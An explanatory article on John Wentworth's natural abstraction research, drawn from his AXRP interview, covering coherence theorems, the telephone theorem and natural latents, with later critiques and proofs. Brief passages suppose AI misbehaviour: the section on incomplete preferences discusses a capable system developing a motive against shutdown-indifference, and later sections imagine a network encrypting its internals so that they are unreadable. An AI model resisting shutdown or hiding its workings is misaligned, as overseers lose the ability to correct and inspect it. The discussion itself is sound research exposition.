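# AXRP episode 15: John Wentworth on natural abstractions and selection theorems

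## The interview and its starting cases, bacteria and markets

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many different kinds of mind, human or artificial, would come to use roughly the same high-level concepts ("tree", "water bottle"), because the structure of the world favours those concepts over others. John Wentworth developed the hypothesis. He is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get artificial intelligence (AI) to do what people want. He explained the hypothesis at length in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, episode 15 of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), which the host, Daniel Filan, published on 23 May 2022. The podcast is a series of interviews about research on catastrophic risks from AI.

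Filan opened the interview by asking what people fail to understand about agency, the cluster of properties, such as having goals and a model of the world, that makes a system seem to act with a purpose. Wentworth replied that people already describe organisms, markets and neural networks in these terms, and that the descriptions seem to capture something real, but that nobody knows how to derive them from the workings of the system. Even a scientist who knew every chemical reaction in a cell, or every number in a neural network, would have no procedure for working out the system's goal and its model of the world. Wentworth wants that procedure. For neural networks the need is practical, because they contain far too many numbers for anyone to read.

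Filan asked why theorists shouldn't study ideal agents directly, since a very powerful AI might resemble an ideal agent much more than it resembles a bacterium. Wentworth agreed that the ideal is the target, but thought that theorists get their hints about it from real agents, which approach it to different degrees. Real agents also provide a test, because a system that does well without fitting the current theory of ideal agents is evidence against that theory. Wentworth's main example was the market, though he later revised this part of the argument.

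### Bacteria that follow sugar

Wentworth came to the question partly through biology, where his example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. When a grain of sugar is dropped into water, the sugar concentration falls with distance from the grain, and *E. coli* will swim toward the sugar. This is difficult because any measurement of the gradient at the scale of one cell is extremely noisy, so the cell has to track the concentration over time.

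As Wentworth described the mechanism, the cell carries sensor molecules on its surface. It attaches phosphate groups to them when they meet sugar and strips phosphates off at a steady rate, so the number attached tracks the sugar outside. On its own that would only measure how much sugar there is. Adaptation turns it into a measure of change: if the sugar merely stays high, the phosphate count drifts back to its baseline. A count above baseline therefore means that the sugar has been rising, and a count below it means that the sugar has been falling. While the concentration rises, the cell keeps swimming the way it was going. When it falls, the cell stops, tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random direction. That is enough to bring a whole tray of bacteria to the sugar. (Textbook biochemistry differs in the details: sugar lowers the phosphate signal, and methyl groups do the adapting.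 The logic is the same.)

Translating chemistry into agency is easy in this one case because people have already done it by hand. The phosphate count works as a crude belief about whether the sugar concentration is rising, and the swim-or-tumble rule serves a goal. The cell has about 4,400 genes, though, and biologists model it with big systems of equations for how quantities of molecules change, with some feedback loops. A computer can run such a model, but the output is a list of concentrations over time, and nothing in it marks which quantities represent the outside world and which are part of the machinery for acting on it. Someone who didn't already suspect that the cell was seeking sugar would have to guess it from watching.

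The bacterium is good evidence that the gap exists, but much weaker evidence that a general method could close it. Wentworth's reason for expecting such a method is closer to a hunch than an argument. He thought the intuition must come from somewhere, and that people can understand mathematically whatever they can understand intuitively.

### Markets that nobody can exploit

The theory seemed more promising for markets. As alignment researchers usually summarise them, coherence theorems show that an agent that avoids certain sure losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility, which means picking the action with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. The standard example of a sure loss is the money pump, in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a penny for each swap and goes round in circles getting poorer. Financial markets are about as hard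 to pump as anything, so a market ought to have a utility function, and Wentworth tried to find it.

He concluded that there isn't one, because the trades a market will accept depend on how it reached its current holdings. He imagined the traders in a market going from 100 shares each of Apple and Google to 150 of each. They might end up willing to trade at two to one if they got there by one route, and at one to one if they got there by another. Filan asked for numbers, but Wentworth had none ready. The following illustration of the effect is not his.

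Two traders own 150 Apple and 150 Google shares between them. One always keeps 2/3 of her wealth in Apple and 1/3 in Google, and the other does the reverse. Let *w* be the Apple-lover's fraction of the total wealth. The fraction of all wealth that the two together want to hold in Apple is then

(2/3)*w* + (1/3)(1 − *w*) = (1 + *w*)/3

and the remaining (2 − *w*)/3 goes into Google. Since there are equally many shares of each, the price of an Apple share, counted in Google shares, has to be (1 + *w*)/(2 − *w*). With equal wealth that is 1, so Apple trades one to one. If the Apple-lover holds 4/5 of the wealth it is 1.8/1.2, or 1.5. The total holdings are the same in both cases. A utility function over those totals would fix a single exchange rate at 150 and 150, and this market has a different rate for every way of dividing the wealth.

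Past trades matter because they determine how the shares are divided. Suppose the two traders start out equally rich, with 100 shares of each company between them, and an outsider sells them another 50 of each for almost nothing. If they each buy half, Apple's price stays at 1. If the Apple-lover buys them all, the two will trade with each other until Apple's price reaches 14/11, about 1.27. Nobody can profit by moving the market back and forth between these states, because with the totals fixed, any such move makes one trader worse off, and that trader will refuse.

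Wentworth called this the non-existence of a representative agent, a phrase from economics, where the proven results are slightly different. In 1953 and 1961 W. M. Gorman worked out when a population's total demand depends only on its total income, regardless of how that income is distributed. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) describes these conditions as so strict that such a representative almost never exists, which fits the illustration. But the paper also builds on an older theorem, under which a population does behave like one consumer if every consumer's preferences are homothetic (a richer consumer buys the same things in the same proportions) and each one's share of income stays fixed. Both traders above have homothetic preferences, so with *w* fixed at 1/2 they act like a single investor who puts half of the total wealth in Apple,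 and with *w* fixed at 4/5 they act like one who puts in 3/5. Each distribution of wealth therefore has its own utility function, and a single function fails only when the distribution changes.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, use Wentworth's phrase for a narrower point. They ask when the average of a population's utilities belongs to the same family of functions as the individual utilities. They show that when people consume their own private goods, this happens only if utility is linear in the goods. For example, if each person has constant risk aversion but the levels differ between people, the average utility doesn't have constant risk aversion. This is a problem for macroeconomists who model a country as one typical consumer, but neither Jackson and Yariv nor Gorman assumed that nobody can exploit the market. Wentworth's claim holds in examples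 like the one above, but the famous theorems don't establish it in general.

### How Wentworth revised the market argument

Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* models a market as a committee in which every member has a veto, rather than as a utility maximiser. Someone might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or mushroom for pepperoni, but be willing to swap either for a pizza with both. These preferences contain no cycle to exploit, but no utility function fits them, since even equal utilities would mean being willing to swap back and forth for free. The preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent. A committee of two, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms, would behave in exactly the same way. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences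 without cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. In a market, the members are the traders, and the distribution of wealth is a hidden internal state that they will never unanimously agree to change.

That made the market an alternative to the ideal of a maximiser with a single goal. Wentworth reasoned that competition and evolution weed out systems that others can drain of resources, but don't particularly select against path dependence, so they should produce committees at least as readily as maximisers with a single goal. He thought humans were probably committees too.

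Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that being impossible to drain is a low bar. An agent should also not pass up certain gains. In Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, somebody offers a market two trades. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the former and Bob the latter, so the committee turns down both, although together they would leave Alice two peppers up and Bob no worse off. Sensible people would accept both, Soares argued, and then Alice would hand Bob a pepper. Even if they couldn't make side payments, they could agree in advance to accept whatever came along, provided that each expected to gain on average. (The dialogue's separate numerical example of path dependence contains a slip: a trader accepts 2.5 peppers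 for a mushroom when the going price is three. The argument about side deals doesn't need it.)

Wentworth conceded that this changed his view somewhat, but pointed out that arguments about clever bargaining won't get the pancreas and the thalamus to make side deals over energy. Soares posted the dialogue in March 2023 and said the conversation behind it was more than a year old, so Wentworth had already heard the objection when he spoke to Filan. He still presented the market in the interview as a sign that something was wrong with the mathematics of ideal agency.

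Wentworth fully reversed his position in June 2023, when he and David Lorell published *Why Not Subagents?* They argued that agents with incomplete preferences end up playing strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some available alternative by the agent's own preferences. Subagents who can make binding commitments to one another have a reason to strike deals that remove the gaps in their preferences, and a committee that has done so looks much more like a single utility maximiser. Market prices still depend on who is rich, and a market that nobody can drain can still lack a utility function over its total holdings, but Wentworth withdrew his inference that a capable agent could be expected to remain without one.

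Some philosophers think he withdrew too much. A few months earlier, Elliott Thornley had criticised the premise that both sides shared, in a post titled *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley reviewed the results cited as coherence theorems and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The best-known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't address exploitation, and one of the axioms is completeness, which is what the two sides dispute. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.

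Thornley examined the usual candidate for a separate money pump that would force an agent to have complete preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, and has no preference between B and either of them. It might trade A for B, then B for A−, and end up worse off. But nothing compels it to make the second trade. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it strictly prefers. If the agent knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences.

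Sami Petersen turned this into a set of proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a direct reply to Wentworth and Lorell. Under Petersen's rule, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of those plans. An agent that follows the rule and reasons backward from its last decision avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty, while its preferences stay incomplete. This matters to Thornley and Petersen because they hope to build AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down. If incompleteness were always a disadvantage, a capable system would have a motive to get rid of it.

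A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule just moves the filling-in of preferences to the start, when the agent chooses its plan. Petersen in effect replies that picking one of several acceptable plans isn't the same as preferring it. I doubt either side has refuted the other, because they are partly answering different questions. Petersen proved that an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences without being wasteful.

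Nobody in the exchange proved anything about whether training or competition would leave those gaps in place, which is a separate question. Wentworth has kept working on positive results. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), which he posted as johnswentworth, gives a small result for a fully deterministic world in which the agent cares only about the state of the world at one final moment.

### Selection theorems and the hypothesis itself

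Wentworth saw coherence theorems as one example of a more general kind of result. *Selection Theorems*, posted on 28 September 2021, defines a selection theorem as a result about which "type signatures" of agent a selection pressure will favour in some broad class of environments. A selection pressure is any process that keeps systems which score well and discards others, such as evolution, the training of a neural network or market competition. The type signature, a term borrowed from programming, covers what kind of mathematical object each part of the agent is (a goal might be one number per outcome, or several), what passes between the parts, and how they are all embedded in the physical system. The theorem needn't mention selection. It can show that systems of one form do strictly better than the rest, which is a reason to expect selection to favour that form.

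On Wentworth's reading, coherence theorems supply a utility function for the goals and a probability distribution for the beliefs. Both apply to a list of bets that somebody has specified in advance, and their only link to the physical system is that it behaves as if it contained them. Even if everyone accepted a coherence theorem, it wouldn't have helped much with the bacterium, because a cell comes with no list of bets and "behaves as if" doesn't specify where in the chemistry the goal is.

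In the interview, Wentworth regretted the name "selection theorems" and said he hoped such theorems would also explain why organisms and some neural networks tend to be modular. DragonGod, who reviewed johnswentworth's *Selection Theorems* on the forum LessWrong, was enthusiastic but pointed out that large language models in their raw form are powerful and don't look much like agents, so theorems about agents alone might miss the systems that matter.

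To find an agent in a physical system, you have to decide where the agent stops and its environment begins, and physics doesn't define that boundary. Wentworth thinks the boundary is itself an abstraction, a high-level summary that leaves out most of the detail, so a researcher who sets out to understand agency ends up studying abstraction. Filan pointed out that one can use the word "agent" without solving the philosophy of language. Wentworth acknowledged that agency, like force or pressure, might have a clean definition that needs no general theory of concepts, but said people weren't finding it very quickly.

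The hypothesis he proposed has three parts:

- The physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many different minds, shaped by selection pressure in this world, would converge.
- Human concepts are, for the most part, among them.
- These abstractions consist mostly of information that is relevant far away, since little of the information in any small chunk of the world reaches distant chunks.

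Wentworth used the water bottle beside him as an example. It contains something like a mole of particles, about 6 × 10²³, and a complete description would have to cover every one. But the bottle is solid, so six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, three for each. The lid adds a few more. Anyone who wants to pick the bottle up, or avoid knocking it over, can use about a dozen numbers and ignore the rest. If the hypothesis is right, an artificial mind that had to deal with bottles would settle on much the same dozen. This is also why Wentworth thinks the hypothesis could help in describing human values to a machine.

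At the time of the interview, the mathematics covered only the part about distance, mainly through a result Wentworth calls the telephone theorem. It did not yet deal explicitly with agents, so the claim that different minds would converge was still a conjecture, supported by examples such as babies who learn what "apple" means after seeing one or two apples.

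## Proofs about which information survives at a distance

Wentworth's telephone theorem describes which information can survive at a distance in the physical world, by analogy with the game of telephone. In that game, players whisper a message down a line. The words are usually scrambled by the end, but the last player can often still guess how long the message was.

### The telephone theorem

In physics, things act directly only on what is near them, so any influence on something distant has to pass through whatever lies between. Wentworth models the world as a huge graph of causes and effects and divides it with Markov blankets, which are sets of variables through which all influence between two parts of a system must pass. In a sequence of nested blankets, M0 encloses a small patch of the world, M1 encloses M0, M2 encloses M1, and so on. If the patch contains a hot toaster, the blankets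 could be successive layers of air around it. They can also be snapshots of one system at successive times, since the past affects the future only through the present.

The order and direction of the layers matter, but the number of metres between them does not. On AXRP, Filan imagined a house with one antenna beaming out *The Simpsons* and another beaming out the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn along one beam would give a different abstraction from layers drawn along the other.

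To measure what gets through, Wentworth uses mutual information. The entropy H(A) is the amount of uncertainty about A, in bits, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after someone learns B. The mutual information is the difference:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

Suppose the message in the game is the result of a coin flip, and each player passes it on wrongly one time in ten. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the flip, the second has 0.32, and the tenth has less than 0.01.

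The proof goes as follows:

1. M2 can contain information about M0 only if it came through M1, and the same holds for every later layer. So I(M0; Mn) never rises as n grows.
2. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. Beyond some layer, each further step loses almost nothing.
3. Let f_n(M_n) be the probabilities that an observer who saw all of layer n would assign to the possible states of M0. If the next layer has lost nothing, an observer there would assign the same probabilities, so f_n(M_n) = f_(n+1)(M_(n+1)).

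That equation means that, in the limit, some feature of each layer matches a feature of the next with certainty. Since f_n(M_n) contains all the information layer n has about M0, any information that survives through all the layers must be in features like this. In the game, the length of the message might be such a feature.

A sealed box of gas is the standard physical example. Take the layers to be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Every collision amplifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so detailed knowledge of their motion soon becomes useless. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay fixed, so an observer can still use them for predictions much later. Soares, who had once hoped to build a similar theory, explained why this might make different minds converge. To predict the velocity of particle 57 after a long time,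 anyone short of omniscient, whether a human physicist or a superintelligence, has to fall back on the same probability distribution, which depends on the energy.

Filan asked where the uncertainty comes from if physics is deterministic, as he believes it is. Wentworth gave the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles any error in the starting positions. A ruler can't distinguish two positions a nanometre apart, but after about thirty collisions that difference grows to a metre. Better instruments only delay the problem, and no observer can hold a complete record of the universe, because an observer has far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe.

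The constraints don't have to be exact at every layer. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, so no string exactly matches its parent. But the average length settles down, because the errors increasingly cancel. Generation *k* has 2^k strings and adds only σ²/2^k to the variance of the average. After *n* generations the total is

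σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^n) = σ²(1 − 1/2^n)

However long this continues, the average remains at least as good as a single measurement of the original string with error σ. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit is an average of this sort, but he hadn't proved it.

Leon Lang, who published a detailed review of the theory with Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner in 2023, described the theorem as close to tautological in a summary he called uncharitable. He said it amounts to the observation that nobody can keep losing information forever. The proof above largely supports his view. It doesn't show that any information survives, or that the surviving information fits into a few variables, and the natural abstraction hypothesis needs both.

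Another reader objected that people often lose information and then recover it. A listener who mishears can ask again a week later, and someone can lose an insight, regain it and write it in a book. Such cases don't contradict the theorem, because a true Markov blanket would include the speaker's memory, which held the information all along. But they make the theorem less useful in practice, since a layer may hold the information where no observer would think to look.

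Wentworth conceded to Filan that the framework can't handle mathematical concepts such as groups, which are clearly natural but don't consist of information travelling through space. He expected the ideas to carry over once someone expressed them in category theory, a very general mathematical language, but doubted that anyone alive understood it well enough to do this.

### Summaries of a fixed size

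The telephone theorem doesn't specify what form the surviving information takes. A list of probabilities for every possible state of M0 would be far too long to store. Wentworth looked for a more compact form using a theorem that Koopman, Pitman and Darmois proved in the 1930s.

The theorem concerns sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that keeps everything the data reveal about an unknown quantity. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of flips and the number of heads are enough, however long the sequence. An exponential family is a set of probability distributions of the form

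P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(u(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity, g(x) is a list of features of the data, u(θ) gives each feature a weight, h(x) doesn't depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The bell curve is an example, with x and x² as its features. For many independent measurements the formulas multiply, so the exponents add, and the feature totals contain all the information the data gives about θ. The list of totals stays the same length however many measurements there are. Koopman, Pitman and Darmois proved the converse, that under some regularity conditions a summary of fixed size exists only for exponential families.

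Repeated independent measurements are a poor model of the world, so Wentworth extended the theorem to networks in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of *D* numbers contains all the information about θ in *n* variables, and *D* is much smaller than *n*, then the distribution has the exponential form except for a relatively small number of variables. A computer could then store an abstraction as a list of features and weights. Physicists already do something like this when they describe a gas by its average energy.

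Wentworth told Filan that the upshot was to use exponential families for abstraction in general. But that requires the information that survives at a distance to fit in a short summary. Soares considered the generalised theorem a fairly shallow consequence of an overly strong assumption. Wentworth had hoped to prove the missing step, but his proof was wrong, and he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was 80% confident the statement itself was false.

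### Finite distances and the choice of variables

Soares's more basic complaint was that the telephone theorem and its relatives apply only in the infinite limit. He constructed a case in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the mutual information in finite versions of the system. Physicists often use equations that work well for finite systems and break down at infinity, but Wentworth's theorems had the opposite problem. Since there are only finitely many windows in the world, Soares asked what the theorems could show about them.

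Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a similar example of a spinning gear. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable in another galaxy, and it certainly doesn't matter by the heat death of the universe. Most of the concepts people care about involve information like this, which lasts only over a limited distance. Wentworth agreed, and later acknowledged that the finite-distance case was harder than he expected.

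They also objected that the results depend on how somebody divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of some point, the position of either one reveals which side the other is on, so their positions share information. But a physicist could describe the same system by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, which might share no information. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so there is a strongly preferred way to choose the variables, and that mixing the states of distant patches makes no sense. Jenner was sceptical, because a centre of mass mixes distant states and physicists find it perfectly reasonable. The critics seem to have the stronger argument here, at least until someone can specify which descriptions count as local enough.

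Encryption raises another objection. Scrambling a message with an unbreakable code preserves all of its mutual information, but the result is useless to anyone without the key. Two minds could therefore have the same information without having recognisably the same concepts. Wentworth accepted this objection entirely. He also admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" in saying it was basically proven that the world has low-dimensional summaries at large distances. He had assumed from his experience of physics that deterministic constraints would be few, and now thought this was arguably false in general.

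Wentworth defended the rough proofs by saying he had left them that way on purpose, because polishing them before he had the right definitions would have wasted effort.

### Natural latents

The work on natural latents answers the complaint about infinity. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2. Each agent explains the observations using a latent variable, a quantity the agent doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

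The answer depends on two properties:

- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given the latent variable. The bias of a die mediates between separate rolls, because once you know the bias, one roll reveals nothing more about another.
- **Redundancy:** each observation is enough on its own to determine the latent variable. The colour of a bike is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it. In the approximate version, at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latent remain after seeing either observation.

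A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because it can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of two well-separated chunks are independent. Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent given the value of some constraint that always holds between them, the same kind of constraint as in the telephone theorem.

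Wentworth and Lorell prove in Theorem 1 that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant. X1 and X2 each determine Λ′, so it is information they share, and everything they share has to go through Λ. In the exact case, X1 and X2 are independent once the value of Λ is fixed. Λ′ is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, so these two functions always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Λ determines Λ′. In the approximate case with two observations, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

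The paper works through an example with a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because when the coin is nearly fair the batches can disagree. A thousand flips pin down the bias to within about 0.03, so the trouble arises mainly when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That has a probability of about 0.06, and in those cases there is roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about the median. The exact calculation gives an average of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median of the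 first batch. (The first batch determines its own median exactly, so a more careful count halves the bound.)

The translatability theorem follows from Theorem 1. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it is a function of Bob's latent as long as his mediates. Conversely, only a natural latent guarantees this. Bob could use a complete record of either X1 or X2 as his latent, since each trivially mediates. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in either case, each observation must determine it, which is what redundancy means.

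This result improves on the telephone theorem because it covers finite systems and comes with error bounds. But Alice and Bob must already agree on their predictions about X1 and X2 and on how to divide the world into those two observations, and Bob's latent must account for everything that connects X1 and X2. The theorem therefore assumes the choice of variables that worried Chan, Lang and Jenner. The encryption problem also remains, because a function from Bob's latent to Alice's can exist without anyone being able to compute it. The paper offers only an intuitive argument that minds will tend to use natural latents, which is that a mind with limited bandwidth benefits from the smallest possible mediator.

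### A proof lost and replaced

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a looser, "stochastic" definition of redundancy, which requires only that once you know one observation, the other adds almost no information about the latent. Neither observation has to determine the latent. The bias of a coin fits this definition well, since 1,000 flips never reveal it exactly. But a stochastic latent can contain any amount of irrelevant noise, and Bob has no reason to have a copy of Alice's noise. As they explained in the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they therefore had to attach a confusing caveat to every result.

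They preferred the deterministic version, the subject of their earlier post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, but worried that it might apply to fewer systems. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. They published their own proof that August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"). They showed that the deterministic error is at most about nine times the stochastic error.

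Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty, but decided to study the proof instead. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. One step relied on an approximation whose error was supposed to vanish as two probability distributions became more alike, but if the probabilities themselves shrank at the same rate, the error did not vanish. Lorell (2025) repaired that step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* by using a different measure of the difference between distributions, but this didn't restore the full result. Theorem 1 and the translatability theorem never depended on the full result, but without it Wentworth and Lorell were no longer assured that the deterministic definition was general enough.

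Lorell posted a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observations X and Y with finitely many possible values, and any latent Λ, some function Γ of the observations satisfies

I(X; Y | Γ) + H(Γ | X) + H(Γ | Y) ≤ 1771 × [I(X; Y | Λ) + I(Λ; X | Y) + I(Λ; Y | X)]

The left side adds up the mediation and redundancy errors of the deterministic latent, and the right side does the same for the stochastic one. The constant, 1,771, is the same for every distribution, however many values the observations can take, but it is too large to be of much practical use. To guarantee a total deterministic error below 0.1 bits, the stochastic errors would have to add up to less than 0.00006 bits.

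Contributors have since cut the constant to 96. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true value is around 2, and one contributor found that it must be at least 1.948. The same contributor extended the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number. The theorem bounds only the sum of the errors. With help from Claude Opus 5, a commenter showed that a stricter version is false because no constant can limit the redundancy errors if the deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one.

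Lorell did not explain the proof in ordinary prose, joking that it was unfit for even impolite company. So the result settles the question of generality but has so far given little insight into why it's true. One of the people who improved the result doubted that it mattered much to the wider research programme.

### What the theory still lacks

In *The Plan* (2025), his annual research update, Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold and said that his main focus had shifted to finding the next one. He listed several gaps. Natural latents determine what information has to pass between the parts of a system, but not how to represent it. Wentworth wants to know, for example, why engineers and scientists so often draw boxes joined by wires. The theory might also identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables for a gas, but it offers no general way to find the law that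 connects them. Nobody knows how to go efficiently from a high-level summary to a realistic sample of the low-level detail. Sampling even a small region requires a realistic boundary, which is itself hard to generate.

Some readers of *The Plan* thought the gaps were much larger than this. One accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and of lumping particular objects, such as one tree, together with categories, such as trees. Another thought that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy. The gas and coin examples don't resolve these objections, because the theory was bound to work best on such simple systems.

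Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a rival formalism to natural latents. It starts from the problem of organizing information so that a mind can retrieve the parts it needs without reading everything.

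## What selection and training produce: later theorems and experiments

The results about distance and natural latents describe which summaries of the world would be useful to a mind. Whether evolution and training produce minds that use those summaries is a separate question. In the 2022 interview, Wentworth's main evidence on that question was how children learn words.

### Babies, apples and encrypted minds

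Wentworth explained on AXRP that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, so they must already have strong expectations about what kinds of things words refer to. A one-megabyte image contains about 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. An apple classifier gives a yes or a no for each of them, which makes 2^(2^8,000,000) possible classifiers. (Wentworth used a rounder figure.) Each label provides at most one bit of information, so a learner with no preference among the classifiers would need labels for essentially every possible image. If there is a fairly short list of natural abstractions in the world, that would explain where babies' expectations come from.

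The counting argument shows that babies have such expectations, but not that a different kind of mind would share them. The baby and the parent have similar eyes and brains, and evolution could have given both of them expectations peculiar to humans. Filan mentioned Jakob Foerster's work at Oxford on a related problem. AI players that train only with copies of themselves can develop arbitrary signals that no outsider would understand, rather like the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to fly. So minds with a shared history may agree only because they share a convention.

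Wentworth also conceded that good performance doesn't force a system to use natural abstractions. A system could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like pure noise, decrypt the result, and still behave optimally. He expected two other pressures to count against this: robustness to small changes in the data, and a preference for broad optima, which are solutions that still work after small changes to the system's parameters.

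A toy case shows why breadth might matter. Suppose a network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. In one design the error is *a*², so *b* can take any value. In another the error is *a*² + *b*². Settings with an error below 0.01 cover an area of 0.4 in the first design and about 0.03 in the second, so a random search would find the first about 13 times as often. For errors below 0.0001, the areas are 0.04 and about 0.0003, and the search would find the first about 127 times as often. An encrypted network would presumably resemble the second design or be much narrower, since a small change to its key would garble everything.

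But training methods such as gradient descent move between nearby settings instead of trying them at random. A commenter on *The Plan* objected that they can therefore learn a complicated solution in a reasonable time only if they can build it from small pieces that each help a little. In one standard problem, a network has to work out whether a hidden subset of its inputs contains an odd number of 1s. Partial solutions don't help, and training time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. So what a network learns depends on whether training can reach a solution in small steps, as well as on how broad the solution is.

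### Whales, and concepts that depend on the observer

Filan objected that people used to classify whales as fish and later changed their minds, so they seem to have had the wrong abstraction. Wentworth replied that the hypothesis allows for some misses, but that this wasn't one. If a word matched no natural abstraction, people who used it would keep confusing each other, because no two of them would have quite the same concept. He thinks of words as pointing to clusters of similar things, with unclear cases at the edges. Whales are at the edge of the fish cluster and also in the mammal cluster. "Fish" is more useful for studying the shape of a whale's body, while "mammal" is more useful for most of what biologists do, such as studying its metabolism or genome.

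That answer makes the best category depend partly on what somebody wants to know. Soto (2024) pushed Wentworth on this point in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Pressure is a useful summary of a gas for people, who care about large-scale patterns, but it might be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one particle.

Wentworth said that pressure would still be natural in that case. As with particle 57 in Soares's example, chaos means this observer has no better basis for prediction than pressure, volume and temperature. An observer who cares about some finer detail, such as the tenth binary digit of the position, can't predict it at all and needs no abstraction for it.

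Soto then argued that the summary must depend on what the observer can measure, so observers with different senses could arrive at different abstractions. Wentworth agreed, but he expected the differences to shrink among generally intelligent agents. In some games, players don't find out how to win until late, so their best strategy is to gather information and resources useful for almost any goal. An agent in that position benefits from learning many abstractions and being able to pick up new ones as needed. For example, people can't see infrared light, but they built thermal cameras.

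Soto found this plausible but wanted a quantitative argument. The exchange usefully weakens the hypothesis. A mind's initial concepts can depend on its senses and goals, and the claim is now that general intelligence compensates for most of the resulting differences.

### Theorems about capable agents

Selection theorems, which describe the structure a selection pressure will favour, could in principle supply such an argument. An old example is the good regulator theorem of 1970. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller follows a deterministic rule, which could be to do the same thing in every situation. People often quote the theorem as showing the much stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

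Their own theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, the probabilities of moving between them are fixed, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state completely. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Then anyone who can see which actions the agent would choose for each goal can estimate *P* with an error of at most

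√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent must bet either that the transition will happen at most *k* times in a series of attempts or that it will happen more often. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, so the value of *k* at which it switches bets gives an estimate of *P*. With *n* = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition of probability 0.5 is at most about 0.053. For a transition of probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.0105, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent needn't know anything about such rare events.

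Richens and colleagues also prove that the requirement for long-term goals is essential, since an agent can be optimal at goals for the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered longer goals.

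This improves on the good regulator theorem, but it shows little about concepts. The problem specifies the states in advance, and the result doesn't require an agent to group them into anything like "apple". The method also infers the model from the agent's choices, so an agent that encrypted all its internal workings would pass the same test.

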